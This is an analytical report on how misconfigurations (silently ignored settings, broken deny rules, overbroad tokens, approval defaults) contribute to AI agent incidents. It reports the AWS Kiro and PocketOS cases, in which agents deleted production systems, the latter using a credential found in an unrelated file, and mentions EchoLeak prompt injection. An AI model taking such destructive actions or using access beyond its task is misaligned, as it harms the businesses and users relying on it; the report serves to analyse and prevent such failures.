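The reply to DeepMind is plausible but has not been established, and it also depends on deployers doing the engineering. Regulators and insurers require airlines to test their procedures, whereas anyone can connect an agent to a payment account in an afternoon. There is little evidence on what deployers do. AI Safety Camp's *Agentic AI Risks Induced by System-Level Misalignment*, a proposal for a research project, describes a "lack of attention to the software engineering layer" and cites an industry survey as showing that companies deploy AI first and secure it later. The survey comes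 from Pynt, a security company with an interest in that conclusion. It covers security controls in general and does not show how many deployers test an agent's configuration before deploying it.

A separate objection is that configuration also affects the risks DeepMind puts first. AI Safety Camp proposes to study how misalignment and weak security controls make each other worse. For example, a misaligned model misusing a payment account can take $50 at a time if the limit is set correctly, but $500 if an employee has typed an extra zero. Classifying the failure as misalignment would be correct but would leave out why the loss was so large.

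### What incident reports would have to record

A sound estimate of how often configuration is at fault would need reports of harm from agents in real use. The public databases cannot supply that estimate, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025). The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor take their cases from news articles, which rarely include an agent's logs, details of the system or the tools it had.

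EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed hidden instructions in an email to make the assistant reveal confidential data. The public notices describe what happened but not how Copilot's filters worked or why the model complied, so an outsider can't determine whether an overly permissive setting contributed.

Ezell and colleagues divide the information that investigators need into what every report should contain and what developers and deployers should keep in case someone asks. The items most useful for finding configuration errors are these:

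| In every report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|
| Exact model and system version | Full logs, including system prompts, user prompts and outside content |
| Non-sensitive runtime settings, such as temperature | The model's reasoning, responses and actions |
| Each tool's version and the actions it allows | A log of changes to the system |
| The services and data each tool can reach | How the agent got access, and with whose credentials |
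| Instructions for using each tool | The state of each tool before, during and after the incident |

For the late mug, these records would nearly settle the matter. The log would contain the sentence about late items as the model received it, and the order record would show that the mug arrived intact. Neither would contain the shop's refund policy, so a report also has to include what the deployer intended, preferably from a document written before the incident. A deployer who has just lost money has a reason to say they never meant to allow the payment.

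Reports would also need a field for configuration. Ezell and colleagues propose classifying system prompts as system factors, and unclear tasks and excessive tool access as contextual factors. This division helps in deciding who should fix what, but the total for either category would not give the share of failures caused by configuration.

Many incidents will have several causes, and a report should list all of them. In a 2024 case that Ezell and colleagues cite, an agent with remote access to its user's computer made changes nobody had asked for and left the machine unusable. The model's judgment and the breadth of its access could both have been to blame. A study should therefore publish two figures, one for incidents in which a configuration error was the only cause found and one for all incidents in which it was a cause.

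Investigators can test a suspected cause by running the incident again with the setting corrected. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep what this requires, including the same model version and access to the system. A model's output varies, so a single rerun would prove little. If the refund agent paid for the late mug in nine of ten runs with the wrong sentence and in none of ten without it, the sentence would clearly be a cause. Investigators have to run the test while the records still exist. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic, for instance, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and stored nothing under its agreements with some customers.

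The choice of incidents matters as much as the detail in each report. To estimate the share of incidents caused by misconfiguration, researchers would have to examine every incident above some level of loss in a group of deployments, whatever its apparent cause, or a random sample of those incidents. To estimate the rate of such incidents per run, they would also need to know how many runs ended without harm.

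Tallies by vendors do not meet that standard. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from a company that sells AI security products, advertises 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Software bugs, model faults or misconfigurations could have caused these cases, and the total doesn't show how many belong to each. The cases could still give leads to investigators who can get the logs and settings from the companies involved.

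## Errors that produce no error message

Investigators can examine only the failures that somebody notices, and software often accepts a bad setting without any sign of a problem. A program can reject a bad setting with a message that names it, crash, ignore the setting, or replace its value with another. An administrator can usually correct a rejected setting within minutes. After a crash, they know that something is wrong but may not suspect a setting. If the program ignores or replaces the value, it keeps running, and the administrator still believes that the setting is in force.

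### How SPEX finds a program's rules and breaks them

In *Do Not Blame Users for Misconfigurations*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2013) compared how seven server systems react to misconfigurations: a commercial storage product, Apache, MySQL, PostgreSQL, OpenLDAP, the file server VSFTP and the web proxy Squid. Their tool, SPEX, works out a program's requirements for its settings from the source code, because manuals are often incomplete or out of date. It then deliberately violates those requirements.

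A developer first marks the places where the program loads its settings, which took between 2 and 29 lines of annotation per system. SPEX then follows each value through the code, from one function to the next, and records a rule wherever the code uses the value in a way it recognizes. It inferred 3,800 rules for more than 2,500 settings:

- **Basic type (1,991 rules).** The storage product converts the text of `log.filesize` into a 32-bit integer, so the value must be one.
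- **Meaning (354).** MySQL passes `ft_stopword_file` to the function that opens files, so the value must name a file.
- **Range (1,155).** OpenLDAP resets `index_intlen` if it is below 4 or above 255, so the valid range is 4 to 255.
- **Dependency (243).** PostgreSQL uses `commit_siblings` only when `fsync` is on.
- **Relation between two values (57).** MySQL's full-text search compares each word's length with a minimum and a maximum, so the maximum must be the larger.

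The researchers checked all the rules by hand and found more than 90% correct. A companion tool then wrote configuration files that each contained one violation, started the system with each file and ran the system's own tests. A reaction counted as good only if it identified the setting by its name, value or line in the file. The tool found 743 bad reactions.

| Bad reaction | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
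| Crashes or hangs | 26 | MySQL crashes if `ft_stopword_file` names a directory |
| Exits without identifying the setting | 35 | Apache reports that it cannot allocate memory when `ThreadLimit` is too high |
| Runs but fails its tests | 83 | MySQL returns wrong search results if the minimum word length exceeds the maximum |
| Silently changes the value | 378 | OpenLDAP turns an `index_intlen` of 300 into 255 |
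| Silently ignores the value | 221 | PostgreSQL ignores `commit_siblings` while `fsync` is off |

In 599 of the 743 bad reactions, or 81%, the software silently changed or ignored the setting. The total excludes violations that the software reported properly, so 81% is a share of bad reactions, not of all bad settings.

Some silent changes reverse what the administrator asked for. Squid treated many on/off settings as off unless the value was exactly `on`, so someone who wrote `yes` or `enable` switched the feature off. In the storage product, an administrator who entered `512MB` got 512 GB because the program ignored the unit and used its own.

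Many developers regard such errors as the user's problem. OpenLDAP crashes if `listener-threads` is above 16, a limit its manual does not mention. When researchers reported this, a developer declined to change the code or the manual, saying the setting was invalid. Another developer replied that anyone who does not work carefully should not be maintaining a server.

Xu and colleagues argue that a setting is an error only because it breaks a requirement the developers chose, often one that users cannot see. Developers already write code to survive disk and network failures, and human mistakes are just as certain to happen. One storage product, for instance, accepted only lowercase letters in one kind of name. Two documents explained this, but several customers still typed capitals. Diagnosing one such case took 75 rounds of communication with the customer.

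The argument is persuasive for mistakes that a program could recognize, and developers confirmed or fixed 364 of the 743 bad reactions. But the argument does not cover every misconfiguration. When the researchers reviewed real cases from four of the systems, they judged that better checks and messages could have prevented 24% to 38% of the parameter errors. In another 18% to 38%, the value broke no rule but wasn't what the user wanted.

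### Latent errors

A latent error is a configuration error that has no effect until the software first uses the setting. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage*, found that latent errors made up 47.6% of configuration cases at a large storage company but 75% of the high-severity ones. The share is higher among severe cases because the settings a program does not need at start-up are often for backup, recovery and error handling, so the error surfaces when something else has already gone wrong.

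HDFS, which stores files across many machines, has a setting for how long to wait while a standby server takes over from a failed one. If an administrator mistypes the number, HDFS starts and runs normally. When the main server fails, the takeover fails too, and the whole file system becomes unavailable. At one Squid user's site, the setting `diskd_program` pointed to a file that did not exist. Squid needed the file only when it rotated its logs, days after starting. It then hung for more than seven hours. Diagnosing the problem took 48 hours and produced two incorrect patches.

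Of 182 reliability and error-handling settings examined in six systems, 37 (20%) had no adequate check before first use. The share ranged from 5% in MySQL to 39% in HDFS. Any code that uses a setting also tests it, as when opening a file reveals whether the file exists, but that test comes too late.

Their tool, PCHECK, moves that test to start-up. It extracts the instructions that use each setting, works out the other values those instructions need, and packs them into a small checking function that runs at the end of initialization. Running the real instructions early could do damage, so PCHECK replaces risky ones with harmless equivalents. For example, MySQL's error-log code closes one file and opens another, but PCHECK's version only checks with the operating system whether MySQL could open the new file. If the checking function hits an exception, an error code or an instruction to abort,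 PCHECK reports the setting by name.

PCHECK detected 44 of 58 latent errors (76%). It caught all 20 errors of type, format or range, 14 of the 19 wrong file paths and 10 of the 19 others. The researchers had found 37 of the 58 errors themselves and had them in mind when they designed the tool. The other 21 had already caused failures for real users, and PCHECK caught 15 of them (71%), which is probably the fairer figure. PCHECK added less than a second to start-up.

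Xu and colleagues also ran PCHECK on 830 configuration files that users had posted online. It reported 282 errors and raised three false alarms. About two-thirds of the errors were specific to the machine running the check, such as a path that did not exist there. Many of those settings were probably correct on the machines they came from, so the users had probably made fewer than 282 mistakes.

PCHECK can find only values that make the code fail. A backup folder that exists but is the wrong one passes.

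### Missing and ambiguous messages

Even when a bad setting causes a visible failure, the error message may not help. *Proactive Detection of Inadequate Diagnostic Messages for Software Configuration Errors* (Zhang and Ernst, 2015) tested four Java programs, including the load-testing tool JMeter and the database Derby. Its tool, ConfDiagDetector, changes one setting at a time by deleting its value, inserting random text, misspelling the value or changing its case. It then runs the program's tests, and when a test fails, it analyzes whatever the program printed.

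ConfDiagDetector accepts a message that contains the setting's name or value, or that means roughly the same as the manual's description of the setting. For example, it accepts "Number of folds must be greater than 1" for the setting `--fnum` because the manual explains that `--fnum` sets the number of folds.

In 25 of 50 distinct cases, the program printed no error message, and in another 18 the message was ambiguous. Three graduate students judged the messages using the manual and disagreed with the tool about only one. According to Zhang and Ernst, the programs' developers confirmed 30 of the 43 cases with a missing or ambiguous message.

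When the researchers gave JMeter an output format that does not exist, it saved the results as XML without reporting an error. When they gave one of Derby's error-logging settings a nonsense value, Derby reported "Unable to establish connection", which would lead most people to check the network. The tool analyzes only failed tests, so it misses any setting whose effect no test covers.

### Settings that an agent harness ignores

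An agent's safeguards are prone to errors that go unnoticed. A spending limit or a rule against a command has no effect until the model attempts something it forbids, so an agent with a broken safeguard behaves normally until then. Claude Code's documentation describes several ways a safeguard can break.

The largest of these errors can make the harness skip a whole settings file. Claude Code's settings files are strict JSON, so an extra comma is a syntax error. The harness shows a dialog about the broken file at the start of an interactive session, but not in an unattended run. There, it skips the broken file or values and continues with the rest, except for some settings that an organization manages centrally. Anthropic recommends running `claude doctor` afterwards to see what was skipped. If the skipped file held the project's deny rules, the agent has by then finished its work without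 them.

A deny rule can also load correctly and match nothing. Anthropic documents these cases:

- The harness accepts `Grep(docs/**)` as a deny rule but never matches a search against it, so the agent can still search `docs`. The rule that works is `Read(docs/**)`.
- In a developer's personal settings file, `Read(/secrets/**)` blocks a folder inside `~/.claude` and leaves the project's own `secrets` folder readable.
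- A `.claudeignore` file has no effect at all, although its name suggests that it hides files from the agent.
- The harness warns at start-up about a deny rule for a tool it doesn't know, but not if the name contains an underscore.

The underscore exemption covers every tool from an MCP server, because the names of those tools all begin with `mcp__`. The exemption presumably exists because the harness gets these names only when it connects to the server. A deployer who mistypes a rule as `mcp__shop__isue_refund` therefore blocks nothing and sees no warning. A text editor that checks the settings against the schema from SchemaStore, a public collection of schemas, will also miss the typo, because that schema accepts any rule beginning with `mcp__`.

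A misspelt allow rule is much easier to notice than a misspelt deny rule. The agent asks for permission to run a command that the deployer thought they had approved, so the deployer looks for the reason. Deployers therefore tend to fix mistakes that restrict an agent too much, while those that leave it too free can stay in the file indefinitely.

Hooks, which are commands the deployer adds to the agent's loop, can also fail without an error message. Anthropic says that "the hook fails silently" if the deployer misspells the name of the tool that should trigger it. Writing the tool names as a list instead of a single string can be worse, because for some kinds of hook the harness then loads none of the file's other hooks. The harness does report this error, but in a dialog that doesn't appear in unattended runs.

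As in PostgreSQL, one setting can depend on another. An organization can set `enforceAvailableModels` to keep the default model within its approved list, but Anthropic notes that the setting has no effect if the list is empty or missing.

Instruction files can fail to load without any error message. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code ignores an instruction, the usual causes are that the file did not load, that it loaded from an unexpected place, or that another file overrode it. The `/context` command lists the files that loaded at the start of a session, but someone has to run it. Codex reads instruction files from the project's root inward and stops at its size limit, so a long general file at the root can prevent it from reading the specific rules for a payments folder. The model then works from the shortened text, which contains no sign that rules are missing.

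These cases show that an agent's safeguards can fail silently, but not how often they do. Claude Code has commands for inspecting what it loaded, but they mostly help deployers who already suspect a problem.

### Agents that lose their state

Some of these errors come from how a deployer packages the agent rather than from the harness. Many agents run in containers, isolated packages of software that platforms such as Docker routinely stop, restart and replace. Data kept only inside a container can be lost when this happens, but an agent framework such as LangGraph needs conversations, and runs waiting for a person's approval, to remain available. The platform and the framework both behave as documented, so the deployer has to make sure this data outlasts the container.

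*Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) examined 433 open-source agent systems that use LangGraph in containers. Of the 265 that need to keep state between requests, 99 (37%) lose it when the container restarts and 110 (42%) when the platform replaces the container. Of 56 systems that pause for human input, 23 (41%) lose the paused run on a restart. In 22 of the 99 systems that lose state on a restart, the deployment includes a permanent store that the agent's state never reaches, so a quick look at the files would suggest the state is safe.

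These figures come from reading code and deployment files. The researchers also ran 12 of the systems and restarted, stopped or replaced their containers. In these tests, 14 of 16 predicted violations, including some unrelated to saved state, caused real failures. In the other two, both in one system, the packaged software contained safeguards that did not appear in the public files.

Mastouri and colleagues counted a conversation as lost if its earlier turns no longer reached the model or if the system replied that it could not find the thread. Only the second kind of loss alerts the user, because when turns are missing the model answers as if the conversation had just begun. The researchers do not report how many losses were of each kind, so it is unclear how often users could tell that something was wrong. After an interruption, one system misleadingly kept listing a run as "in progress"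 although nothing would ever resume it.

Not all of these failures are misconfigurations. Of 122 repairs the researchers found in project histories, 95 changed only the application's code, which suggests that the failures were software bugs. Another 22 changed only deployment files, for example to put a database on storage that outlives the container, and the failures they fixed fit the definition of misconfiguration well.

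### Why prose settings are worse placed

In most of the cases above, a program could have rejected the setting but did not. No such program exists for a sentence in an instruction file. The parser that reads a structured setting can reject a value in the wrong format, but the model will act on some interpretation of whatever text it gets.

Claude Code's `language` setting has a name and a value like any structured setting, but the harness passes the value unchanged to the model as an instruction to respond in that language. Anthropic states that a misspelt language name therefore reaches the model as written and produces no error.

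Models cope with small mistakes far better than parsers do, and a model that reads "refnud" will probably take it for "refund". Sentences with two sensible readings cause more trouble. For example, if a refund agent's AGENTS.md requires staff approval for "a refund over $50" and a customer reports three broken lamps at $40 each, the model could treat them as three refunds that need no approval or as one $120 refund that does. The model may point out the ambiguity, but nothing forces it to, and in an unattended run there may be nobody to read what it writes.

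A prose setting can also work on some occasions and not on others. Anthropic says a model may not follow an instruction that is vague, conflicts with another, or is in a long file, where each rule gets less attention. PostgreSQL ignores `commit_siblings` every time `fsync` is off, so a single test can expose the problem. But if a deployer tests an instruction once and the agent obeys, that is much weaker evidence that the agent will obey it again.

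### The refund limit with its key misspelt

Suppose an employee at the refund shop edits the settings file and drops a letter from the name of the limit:

```yaml
refund_limt_usd: 50
above_limit: wait_for_staff_approval
```

What happens next depends on how the shop's programmer wrote the payment program.

| How the program handles the file | Result |
|---|---|
| Rejects names it doesn't know | Stops at start-up and reports `refund_limt_usd` |
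| Insists on having a limit | Stops at start-up and reports that `refund_limit_usd` is missing |
| Compares each refund with an empty value | Starts normally and crashes at the first refund |
| Uses a built-in limit of $200 | Pays refunds of up to $200 at once |
| Treats a missing limit as no limit | Pays any refund at once |

A schema that rejects unknown keys would give the shop the first result. Suppose instead that the program treats a missing limit as no limit. The agent refunds the $30 mug as before. For the $120 coat, it follows AGENTS.md and asks staff, who approve the payment. The line `above_limit: wait_for_staff_approval` is still in the file and looks right, but it never takes effect because there is no limit to exceed.

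Some weeks later, a customer writes that a $400 coffee machine arrived broken. The model overlooks the instruction about staff and calls `issue_refund` directly. If the key had been spelled correctly, the payment program would have held the money until someone looked at the claim. Instead, it pays the $400 immediately, and the log records an ordinary successful refund. The model's lapse and the missing letter both caused the payment, but only the lapse is visible in the record of the run.

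A tool like SPEX could have warned the programmer before anyone made the mistake. It would infer that `above_limit` depends on `refund_limit_usd`, remove the limit, and report that the program silently ignores the approval rule. PCHECK's method would probably miss both the version that crashes on an empty value and the one that pays without limit. The crash happens when the program compares the limit with a refund amount, and PCHECK skips instructions that need a value it cannot work out in advance, such as one that arrives with a request. In the other version, the payment succeeds and raises no exception. ConfDiagDetector's method would help only if the shop's tests included a refund that the program should hold. The shop could run that test by hand just before the agent goes live, by requesting $51 from a test account and checking whether the money is paid out.

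## Permissions, credentials and defaults that allow too much

The shop with the misspelt configuration key lost a limit it had meant to set. An agent can be just as unrestricted when every setting is spelled correctly and works as documented, if the deployer has chosen a value that allows more than the task needs. This mistake usually causes no symptoms, because an agent whose job is to read payment records can read them equally well with a credential that also lets it move money.

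### How an agent's settings combine

An agent's effective authority is the set of actions it could complete if the model attempted them. To act on an outside service, an agent needs a tool that can send the request, an approval mode that lets the call through, a credential that the service accepts and a network connection to the service. These form a route, and the agent can use that route only for actions that all four allow. For example, a tool that can request any refund can't issue one if its credential is read-only.

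Most agents have several routes, and when one fails the model can try another. The agent's authority is therefore everything that at least one route allows:

```
authority = (tool A ∩ approval A ∩ credential A ∩ network A)
          ∪ (tool B ∩ approval B ∩ credential B ∩ network B)
          ∪ ...
```

The intersection (∩) contains only the actions that every part allows, and the union (∪) combines the actions available through each route. Tightening route A achieves little if route B allows the same actions.

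An agent's broadest credential often determines how much it can do, because the tool list, approval settings and network access tend to be loose. Many coding agents have a shell, a tool that runs any command the model writes, so their tool list rules out very little. If the deployer has also turned approval off and left the network open, only the credentials limit what the agent can do to outside services. The agent can use any credential in a file it can read, including one that isn't listed in its configuration.

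Some agents could also expand their own permissions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform on which coding agents help scientists run large computations. By default, its agents can edit the user's project and data folders without asking, but they need approval to write anywhere else in the user's home directory. Without this requirement, an agent could edit its own configuration file and change its permissions.

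### Defaults that users keep

Many of these values are defaults, which a product uses until someone changes them. Xu, Jin and colleagues, in *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!* (2015), measured how often administrators of server software change defaults. For a commercial storage system, they had the settings of every customer on one version, many thousands in all. They also collected complete configuration files that users had posted online, 168 for Apache and 260 for MySQL. Finally, they checked how many reported errors in these systems and in Hadoop came from a default that the user should have changed.

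| System | Settings studied | Changed by over half of users | Changed by under 1% of users | Errors caused by wrongly keeping a default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage system | 412 | 6.1% | 54.1% | 94 of 207 (45.4%) |
| Apache | 90 | 16.7% | 31.1% | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |
| MySQL | 221 | 10.0% | 49.8% | 24 of 45 (53.3%) |
| Hadoop | – | – | – | 12 of 40 (30.0%) |

Between 23% and 33% of the settings had not been changed by any user. The storage figures are the most reliable, because people often post a configuration file when they already have a problem.

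A wrong default can work well for months before it causes a failure. By default, Hadoop stored its data inside `/tmp`, a folder for temporary files, and users who kept that setting lost data when their machines restarted. Xu and colleagues suggest that people tend to keep the settings that worked on the first run without reviewing the rest.

Most of the errors in which users wrongly kept a default involved settings that many other users had changed. In the storage system, only 3.2% of these errors involved a setting that fewer than 5% of customers had changed. Hiding obscure settings, the paper's main proposal, would therefore have directly prevented few of them. Hiding safeguards could also be risky, since a spending limit that hardly anyone sets may still protect a particular shop.

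The study also found that users mostly change settings whose effects they can see, and they seldom see the effects of a permission that is too broad.

### How often users turn approval off

Coding agents usually require user approval by default. Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action, according to The Greek Courier's repost of Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Amazon describes the default of its coding agent, Kiro, similarly.

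Many users then turn approval off. New users of Claude Code let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises steadily with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic suggests that part of the rise comes from people adjusting the product to their preferences as they get to know it. Users change this default, unlike most server settings, probably because they notice it dozens of times a day.

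An approval step limits an agent's authority only if the user sometimes refuses, and users who leave approval on rarely do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make approval decisions, cites a 93% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts. That alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests may be harmless, and the study's participants looked harder at requests that seemed risky or unexpected.

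Users may also be unable to tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it means approving everything in the script.

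The 80 cases are 28% of the reports. This does not show that automatic approval makes harm more likely, because nobody knows what share of all the work behind those reports used it. If that share was also around 28%, automatic approval made no difference to the likelihood of harm.

A developer who turns on automatic approval in a throwaway test folder, knowing what the agent can reach, has accepted the risk, so the setting is not a misconfiguration. It becomes one when the developer is wrong about what the agent can reach, for example because a production password is in the same folder.

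Vendors have tried to reduce approval prompts without removing them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that 15 production systems use some form of approval during a run. In some of these, including Codex, the agent acts freely inside a sandbox and asks only when it needs to go outside. This works well for files on the user's machine but is less effective for outside services, because once the sandbox lets a request through to a payment company, only the credential limits what the request can do.

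Users could instead write standing rules in advance, but participants in an earlier experiment cited in *Let the Agent Do It?* chose "ask" for most of these rules, which brings back the prompts. Automated permission systems tested on a benchmark called AmPermBench missed some excessive actions when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous, according to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026).

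### Applications that start without a login

The defaults for who may give an agent orders are often looser than the defaults for approval. In May 2026, Microsoft's Defender security researchers described AI applications that customers had put on the internet with weak or missing authentication, a combination Microsoft calls an exploitable misconfiguration. Microsoft says that more than half of the successful attacks it sees on cloud-native workloads (programs built to run on cloud clusters), including AI applications, begin with a misconfiguration.

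Microsoft found that 15% of remote MCP servers, which supply tools to AI agents, let anyone use them without authentication. In some cases this exposed ticketing systems, personnel systems and private code. The MCP standard supports authorization but does not require it. In the cases Microsoft describes, the server also carried out each request with its own permissions instead of those of the person or agent asking, so anyone who could reach the server had the same access it did.

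Microsoft sells a product that detects such exposures, and it does not give the number of servers behind the 15%. The defaults it describes are easier to check:

| Application | On the internet by default | Login required by default | What an outsider could reach if it was exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mage AI, for data and AI pipelines | Yes, with the official Kubernetes package | No (since changed) | Commands with nearly full control of the cluster |
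| kagent, for agents that manage clusters | No | No | Agents that can start privileged programs |
| AutoGen Studio, for building groups of agents | No | No | Agent configurations and keys for AI services |

Mage AI used to leave authentication off by default, and attackers exploited this in real deployments. A deployer could have followed the official installation instructions exactly and still have given strangers control of the cluster, so the earlier argument against blaming users for misconfigurations is especially strong here. Mage AI turned authentication on by default after Microsoft reported the problem.

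The other two applications are harder to judge. Leaving out the login is tolerable on a private network, and a deployer can have good reasons to make an application public. Doing both is dangerous, so this is an inconsistency between a setting and its environment. The person who opens the network may not have installed the application and may not know that it has no login.

### The Kiro disruption

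In the best-known dispute about an agent's access, both sides agree that the access was too broad but disagree about whether the agent was to blame. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) let Kiro, its AI coding tool, make changes to a system that customers used. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that service was interrupted for 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* covers both that report and AWS's reply.

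Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the event briefly interrupted one service, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that it received no customer inquiries about it. In The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage*, an AWS spokesperson added that the engineer was using a role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on) "with broader permissions than expected".

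The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving another of Amazon's AI tools. Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false.

The two accounts of the December event are largely compatible. According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions, and the engineer did not need the second person's approval that is normally required. AWS says the permissions were broader than expected, which is close to the definition of a misconfiguration. Those permissions made the deletion possible, and if the report is accurate, Kiro decided to carry it out.

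AWS argues that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. A person with that role could also have deleted the environment, but that doesn't mean a person would have. An organization gives an engineer broad access partly because it trusts the engineer's judgment, so the same role can be too broad for an agent that hasn't earned that trust.

AWS points out that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but a senior employee told the Financial Times that the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". If so, the engineers had either changed that default or approved the agent's requests without examining them, and AWS has not said which.

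Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to blame access controls. Its later statements have also drawn doubt. Fortune (2026) reported in March that internal documents about a later series of incidents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, and that the reference had disappeared before the meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one of them involved AI and that the cause was unrelated to AI. These doubts don't show that the December permissions were correct, and AWS itself responded by requiring peer review for production access.

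AWS has since begun to address the problem of agents running under an engineer's role. In December 2026 it previewed separate identities for agents, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026). An agent with its own identity can have fewer permissions than the engineer who starts it, if someone configures it that way.

### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. On April 24, 2026 (the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*), its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. Jer Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of a system where developers try out changes. When it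 ran into a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It used a Railway token it found in an unrelated file, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Accounts of that token differ:

- Crane says PocketOS had created it only to add and remove web domains, and that nothing warned the company it could also delete data. Crane also says that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource.
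- Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says it was an account token, the broadest of four kinds of access, and that narrower kinds existed.
- Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, writes that PocketOS allowed the agent "to operate with production-level access".

The first two accounts are compatible on the main point, since a company can create an account token and intend it only for domains. Jacobs's wording suggests that PocketOS gave the agent this access on purpose, but Crane and Abdelwahab both say that the agent found the token on the user's machine. Either way, the agent had the same effective authority. It could read the file containing the token and reach Railway, so it could do everything the token allowed, including actions on production that its staging task did not require.

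Railway's documentation, in *Public API*, lists a project token that reaches only one environment in one project. A project token for staging would have had no access to the production database. But if PocketOS needed the token to manage its live service's domains, it would have needed one for production, and that token might still have been able to delete the database. Crane seems to be right that Railway did not offer tokens restricted to particular operations. When a user asked about read-only access in *API token read only access*, a thread on Railway's forum, the answer was that tokens inherit the user's own access.

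Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required. So the token was misconfigured, and the product's design made that likely. Crane says PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do.

PocketOS also had written rules for the model, which afterwards listed the ones it had broken. Many headlines repeated this "confession", but it is weak evidence of why the model acted, because a model asked to explain itself will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The main rule it quoted concerned destructive commands in Git, a tool for managing versions of code, and did not mention databases. A better rule would only have made the deletion less likely, but a token without permission to delete would have prevented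 it.

The damage also depended on whether anyone could undo the action. Deletions in Railway's dashboard took effect after 48 hours, but the same deletion through its API was immediate and made the backups appear to be gone. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent the next day helping rental companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers arrived to collect cars. Railway later recovered the data and now applies the 48-hour delay to both kinds of deletion.

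### A full-access key for the refund agent

Customers of the refund shop often ask whether their money is on its way. An employee therefore connects the agent to the payment company's MCP server, so that it can look up the status of a payment:

```yaml
payment_server: payments.example.com
payment_server_tools: all
payment_server_approval: never
payment_server_credential: vault/payments-full-access
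```

Each of the four lines sets one part of a new route. The key has full access, although the employee believes it is read-only. With a read-only key, the other three lines would be harmless, because any tool that tried to move money would fail. The server's tools include one for refunds and one that transfers money to any bank account. Neither goes through the shop's own payment program, so the $50 limit does not apply to them.

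To work out the largest possible loss, we can ignore new sales and assume that the shop has $40,000 in its payment account, which nobody checks from Saturday morning until Monday. The shop could still refund 600 orders, each worth at least $50, and the payment program allows one refund per order.

With the full-access key, the agent could lose the entire $40,000. If it had a read-only key instead, it could lose money only through the payment program, which would pay up to 600 refunds of $50, or $30,000, without staff approval because the limit applies to each refund and not to the total. If the shop also capped the payment program at $500 a day, the largest loss over the two days would be $1,000.

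| Key for the payment server | $50 limit per refund | $50 limit per refund and $500 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Read only | $30,000 | $1,000 |

The daily cap provides no protection while the agent has the full-access key, because the agent can bypass the program that enforces the cap. Replacing the key without adding the cap saves only $10,000 in the worst case.

The two ways of losing $30,000 or more are not equally likely, though. To lose that much through the payment program, the agent would have to make 600 wrong refunds. It could do this by misreading a rule and applying it to every order, but that would take time and leave 600 entries in the log. With the full-access key, the agent could empty the account in a single wrong transfer. Refunds also go to the shop's own customers, some of whom might return the money, while a transfer can go to anyone.

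Testing ordinary requests would not reveal the error, because the agent answers questions about payment status correctly with either key. Reading the configuration file would reveal it only if the key's name described its access, as it does here. The shop has to check the key's permissions in its account at the payment company, or try a $1 transfer with the key and confirm that the company refuses it.

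## Instructions that are missing, contradictory or out of date

A payment key always allows the same actions, but the effect of an instruction in AGENTS.md can vary because the model interprets it together with everything else in its context. The instruction may contradict another or describe a policy that has since changed, and the deployer may have left out instructions the agent needed.

Dos Santos and colleagues looked for six such problems in 100 instruction files from popular open-source projects, 39 named AGENTS.md and 61 named CLAUDE.md. The six problems came from 14 articles by individual developers and companies such as Anthropic and GitHub. The researchers used a simple threshold to detect two of the problems. For the other four, they gave each file to a language model with a separate prompt for each problem, and one researcher then checked every warning by hand.

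| Problem | How the researchers detected it | Files flagged | Confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style rules that a formatter or similar tool already enforces | Language model | 62 | 58 |
| Excessive length | 200 lines or more | 42 | – |
| Instructions that only rare tasks need | Language model | 35 | 29 |
| Contradictory instructions | Language model | 28 | 16 |
| No edits since the file's creation | A single entry in the version history | 24 | – |
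| References to other documents with no explanation | Language model | 16 | 14 |

The researchers found at least one problem in 91 of the files. They do not report searching for problems that the model missed, so the confirmed counts could be too low.

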